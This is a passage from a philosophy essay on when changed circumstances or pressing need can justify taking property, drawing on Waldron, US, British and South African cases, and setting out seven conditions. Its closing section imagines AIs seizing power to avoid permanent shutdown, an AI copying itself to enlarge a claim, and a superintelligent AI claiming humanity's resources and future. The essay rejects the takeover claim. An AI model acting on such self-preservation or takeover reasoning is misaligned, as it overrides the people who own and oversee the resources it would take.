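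Lower courts soon used the decision to reject claims for money too. Later in 2005 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that laches barred the Cayuga Indian Nation's claim to possess its former land, and so overturned an award of about $248 million. The Oneida Indian Nation of New York later complained to the Supreme Court that the appeals court had rejected its damages claims because of "equitable considerations", but the Court declined to hear the case. These rulings are harsher than the supersession thesis, which still allows compensation and gives no weight to delay alone. On Waldron's view, a tribe with a good claim to damages should have received the money even if it could not have the land.

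Lawful owners can also lose land, but courts treat this quite differently. In the mid-1960s Hawaii's legislature found that 72 private landowners held 47 per cent of the state's land, and the state and federal governments held almost 49 per cent. Thousands of families owned their houses but had to lease the land underneath. A 1967 statute let them ask a public agency to buy the land compulsorily and sell it to them, no more than one lot each. A federal appeals court called this a naked attempt to take A's property and give it to B, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984; opinion reproduced on FindLaw). The Court said that a taking that served only a private person's interests would be void even if the owner were compensated, but that breaking up such concentrated ownership was a public purpose. The statute required payment of fair market value,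 which the Court assumed without deciding was adequate.

Britain gave owners less under the Leasehold Reform Act 1967, which let people living in houses on long leases buy the freehold, the landlord's underlying ownership, even if the landlord did not want to sell. Between 1979 and 1983, tenants bought some 80 properties in Belgravia, an expensive part of London, from the trustees of the Duke of Westminster's family estate. For the less valuable houses, they paid roughly the value of the site and nothing for the building. The trustees put their total loss at about £2.5 million. In *Case of James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the trustees' right to property. It held that a compulsory transfer between private people can be in the public interest if it aims to make the law fairer, and that the price must normally bear a reasonable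 relation to the property's value but need not be the full market price.

Neither court suggested that the owners' titles had lapsed. Supersession ends an entitlement, whereas compulsory purchase assumes that the owner still has one and is therefore due some compensation. The low price paid to the trustees in Belgravia is consistent with this, because Parliament thought that less of the property was really theirs. In its view, leaseholders and their predecessors had in effect already paid for the buildings through the original purchase of the lease and years of repairs.

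### Can compensation be nothing?

If the price depends on how much of the property is really the owner's, it might in some cases fall to zero. South Africans are arguing about this now. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act in January 2025, after an attempt to amend the constitution failed in 2021, according to Briefly News' *Ramaphosa's Legal Team Defends Expropriation Act in Western Cape High Court*. Section 12(3) lists circumstances in which it may be just to pay an owner nothing. In August 2026, three judges in Cape Town heard challenges to the Act from several organisations, including AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, and the Democratic Alliance, a party in the governing coalition.

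The president's lawyer, Ngwako Maenetje, told the judges that the constitution has always required "just and equitable" compensation, and that in exceptional cases this may be nothing. Officials would have to consider all the circumstances, and the courts would make the final decision. Mark Oppenheimer, for the Rule of Law Project, answered that the constitution requires the state to pay. "You cannot pay an amount of nothing," he said, according to the Sunday Times' *Presidency defends ‘just and equitable’ standard in Expropriation Act* (2026).

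The Democratic Alliance objects to the Act's procedure. As Daily Maverick's *Unpacked* (2026) explains, the Act gives the parties 180 days after a notice of expropriation to take a dispute to court. The Alliance argues that in a disputed case the state can issue this notice only after a court has settled the dispute, so the 180 days could only begin after the dispute was over. As of late August, the court had not ruled.

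Many of the land titles at stake date from a time when the law excluded black South Africans from most of the country. If the state returns a farm to the family that lost it, that is restitution. If it gives the farm to somebody else who needs land, that is a new taking, even if the reason for the policy is historical. The present holder could argue that circumstances had superseded the family's claim, but that argument would not answer a claim based on current need.

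### Need, and whether anything else would meet it

A forward-looking version of the supersession thesis would have to explain when changed circumstances can justify taking something from a holder with a good title. The rest of this section builds such a principle from seven conditions, all of which a taking must meet.

The claimant must have a pressing need, such as for water to survive or a safe place to live. Using the resource better is not enough, because the colonists' argument would then also justify a more productive farmer in taking the colonists' farms.

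The two cases of compulsory purchase are the best objection to this condition. The Hawaiian lessees and the Belgravia tenants already had homes, and the Belgravia tenants could have stayed on as ordinary tenants when their leases ended. At least 25 of the 80 Belgravia buyers sold within a year, and one made a profit of £116,000. If those takings were just, a taking can be just without a pressing need.

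But those takings depended on a decision by a legislature, which can change the rules of property much as it can raise taxes. A tenant had no right to buy the freehold before Parliament created one, but F has a claim to G's water in the drought regardless of what laws have been passed. So need is essential when a claim depends only on changed circumstances. Need may not be essential when the holder and claimant live under the same legislature, which can have other good reasons to redistribute property.

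The taker must also show that nothing less intrusive would meet the need in time. Islanders cannot demand another country's coast if a sea wall would save their own. The City of Tshwane in South Africa failed on this point, among others. People had lived unlawfully on private land for so long that they had built a community there. The landowner obtained an eviction order, and the court told the city to find the occupiers somewhere else to live. The city tried to expropriate the land instead. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled that the city had no lawful authority to do so and was trying to avoid the court's order, according to Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order*. The occupiers' need was real, but the city could not meet it by shifting its own duty to the landowner.

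Other remedies should count against a new taking only if somebody will actually provide them before it is too late. Otherwise a holder could always point to some other remedy. A state could tell the islanders to try a richer state, which could tell them to build a wall. The European judges in the Belgravia case rejected a test of strict necessity and treated other remedies as only one factor to consider. That approach is reasonable for a legislature choosing between reforms, but too lenient for a claim that depends entirely on need, because a need that something else can meet is not a need for this particular resource.

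### When claimants create their own need

Anyone who can create a need can get around these two conditions, as do families who build an outpost above a village and later demand the village's water for their children, or an AI that makes nine copies of itself and asks for ten shares. The claimant must therefore not have deliberately created the need. This requirement also reduces the moral hazard that critics find in the supersession thesis.

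But the children on the hill and the raiders' infants in Waldron's example did not engineer their need, so the condition cannot be absolute. It works better as a rule that people who engineer a need should meet it first from their own resources, and the holder should provide only what is still missing. The families on the hill can take their children to live in Israel, so the holder need not provide anything. If the raiders have lost everything, their infants should get G's water, and the raiders should pay for it when they can.

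What counts as engineering also matters. A couple who have children on a low island foresee that the children will need a home, but they aren't having them in order to claim someone else's home. A company that starts thousands of AIs, knowing it can power them for only a month, is much closer to the raiders.

### How much, and for how long

The taking may cover only what the need requires and must leave the holder with enough. The 50 units that F takes in the drought meet both requirements. Vattel's colonists would have left the hunters only a tenth of their land.

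Few people would deny that holders may keep what they need to survive. Someone who thinks we should save the greater number might still want to give all the water to a larger group of newcomers. But a lottery also counts every life equally, and it gives G's members a chance of surviving.

Beyond survival, "enough" is harder to define. Vattel thought that hunters had enough if they could live by farming, though this would have destroyed their way of life. But if holders may define "enough" for themselves, a duke can say that his way of life requires a deer park. Nine's test for neglect has the same difficulty, because it relies on the holder's own culture. A fair test might be whether a community could continue its way of life after the taking, not whether every member could keep the same comforts. The hunters could not continue theirs on a tenth of their land, whereas losing the deer park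 would only deprive the duke of a comfort.

Egalitarians will object that the condition lets rich holders keep too much. On Oahu, Hawaii's most urban island, 22 landowners held 72.5 per cent of the freehold titles. If everyone there had been adequately housed, no pressing need would have required these landowners to sell any lots. An egalitarian can reasonably call this concentration of ownership unjust and want a legislature to change it. But it would have been just as unjust if circumstances had stayed the same, so egalitarians don't need a principle about changed circumstances to make this complaint.

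A taking can also fail to meet the need. *The economics of the land question* (Maseko, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a hectare into production in South Africa at R40,000 to R60,000 and says that water rights can take two years to obtain. Settling 10,000 new farmers on ten hectares each would therefore require R4 billion to R6 billion a year for three years. Taking a farm from its owner does little for a landless family with no money for seed. The condition therefore rules out a taking that deprives one person of land without giving another a living from it.

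If the need passes, the holder should get the resource back, as G does under dormant supersession when the rains return.

The best objection to this condition comes from the supersession thesis itself. F could promise to leave, stay anyway, and eventually acquire a right to remain because its grandchildren had grown attached to the place. Reversal therefore works well for water, electricity or money, but badly for land on which people build homes. Nobody could expect the islanders to plan schools and hospitals for a country they had only on loan. Where a return would be unrealistic from the start, those deciding whether to take should treat the loss as permanent and require more compensation. In other cases, a court could set a date for reviewing the arrangement, so that the new users know from the start that they may have to leave.

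### Who decides

Someone must also establish that the claimant meets all these conditions. Kant's objection to letting colonists judge how much land hunters need applies to every claimant who stands to gain from the answer and every holder who stands to lose. The decision should therefore come from an authority accountable to both sides. This condition also explains why the Tshwane ruling was right even though the occupiers needed homes. The city was a public body, but nobody had given it the power it used.

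The condition is hard to dispute in principle, but such an authority often does not exist. Australians and Tuvaluans, for example, share no legislature. A needy claimant could die before such an authority was created, and a holder who wanted to avoid sharing would have good reason to prevent its creation.

The law already lets people use another's property in an emergency without going to a judge first, but it does not make their own judgement final. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family sailing on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock during a storm. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore. Vermont's Supreme Court held that the family could sue, because necessity gave them a right to tie up without permission. A court could still examine afterwards whether there had really been an emergency, and the right to use the dock lasted only as long as the storm.

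An authority may also formally answer to both sides while one of them always loses. The landowners who sued in Hawaii were trustees of an estate that a Hawaiian princess had left to found schools, which give preference to Native Hawaiian children. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs and the Queen Liliuokalani Trust asked the Supreme Court to rule against the statute, which the state's elected legislature had passed. The Court thought judges should have only a very narrow role in reviewing a legislature's judgment of what counts as a public use. Such limited review may be acceptable when the landowners are a wealthy interest group with influence over the legislature, but it is much less acceptable when they are a permanent minority with a history of losing land to the majority. Such a minority needs judges who will examine the legislature's reasons closely, or a say in the decision that the majority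 cannot outvote.

### What the holder should receive

Compensation is the most contested condition, but a second storm case supports it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. The shipowner had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense, so it seemed fair that the dock owner should not bear the loss. The same reasoning applies if F survives the drought on G's water and can later repay some of it.

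There are good arguments against requiring compensation. On Nozick's view, G has lost nothing for which anyone must pay. People who need water and own nothing cannot pay anyway. Even in the Belgravia case, where the judges held that owners must normally receive some compensation, Judge Thór Vilhjálmsson concluded that the relevant article of the European Convention does not contain a right to it.

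These arguments show that the needy do not always have to pay, but not that the holder should always bear the whole loss. Taxpayers receive no compensation because other people pay tax too. When one state cedes a coast to a people that many states could have taken in, the others should compensate it for carrying their share of the burden. Paying nothing is easier to defend if the holder gives up only something that others created. Suppose the state spent R5 million on irrigation that raised the value of a neglected farm from nothing to R5 million. If the farm were then taken without compensation, the owner would lose a windfall, though he might have borrowed against it. If he had bought the farm for R5 million in good faith, he would lose his savings, and the case for paying him nothing would largely disappear. So the amount should depend on what the holder contributed or gave up, and on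 whether other people are bearing their share.

### Two claims by AIs

An imagined dispute shows how the principle would apply to unused resources. Ten thousand AIs with moral standing run on computers in a remote valley. The firm that made them has gone bankrupt and can no longer power them from its own generators. They need five megawatts to keep running. If the power fails, they will permanently cease to exist, because the equipment to save and restart them will take six months to arrive. The only power station nearby belongs to a smelting company, which has closed its smelter and leaves 40 megawatts unused. The company refuses to sell them electricity at any price.

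In a second dispute, an AI far more capable than humanity lays claim to everything humans hold, including control over their future, because it would create more value with these things than humans would.

| Condition | How contested | Five unused megawatts | Everything humans hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing need | Contested where both sides share a legislature | Met | Not met |
| No less intrusive remedy | Somewhat | Met for six months | Not met |
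| Need not engineered | Contested where innocent dependants suffer | Met by the AIs, but not by their maker | No need to assess |
| Only what is needed, with enough left | The minimum hardly, the upper limit more so | Met | Not met |
| Authority answerable to both sides | Little in principle | Met only if someone represents the AIs | Not met |
| Compensation | Strongly | Possible | Impossible if humans die out |
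| Reversal | Strongly for land, less for power | Met | Impossible if humans die out |

The first claim succeeds if a court with authority over the company orders the supply after hearing someone who represents the AIs, much as a guardian represents a child. If the power were about to fail before any court could meet, the case of the family at the dock would be a fair precedent for connecting the cable first and answering for it afterwards. Over 180 days the AIs would use 21,600 megawatt-hours, which at £40 each would cost £864,000. What remains of the bankrupt firm should pay first, since it made beings it could not support. Once the storage equipment arrives and someone has guaranteed to restart the AIs, the company can have its five megawatts back.

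The AIs would not have a claim to the other 35 megawatts just because the power was unused. If they wanted it to think faster, they would have to buy it or persuade a legislature that the company should not be allowed to leave so much idle. The company loses little if the AIs take power it isn't using, but only their need gives them a claim to it.

The second claim fails almost every test. The AI does not need humanity's homes and farms, since it could use unclaimed sunlight in space instead. It would leave the holders with nothing, and it would be deciding in its own favour. Even if humans had first invited it to judge the matter, it could not compensate them or give the world back once they were extinct. This verdict does not depend on the inversion argument, that supersession usually protects whoever is in possession.

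Someone could strengthen the claim by supposing a case of pressing need, in which a trillion AIs cannot leave the earth and will all die unless they get all the power and land that humans use. These AIs would meet the first condition, and perhaps the second, but the taking would still leave eight billion people without enough to live on. Anyone who thinks that only numbers matter would let the AIs take everything. They should also let 500 strangers drink all the water at G's waterhole while G's 50 members die, even if everyone involved is human.
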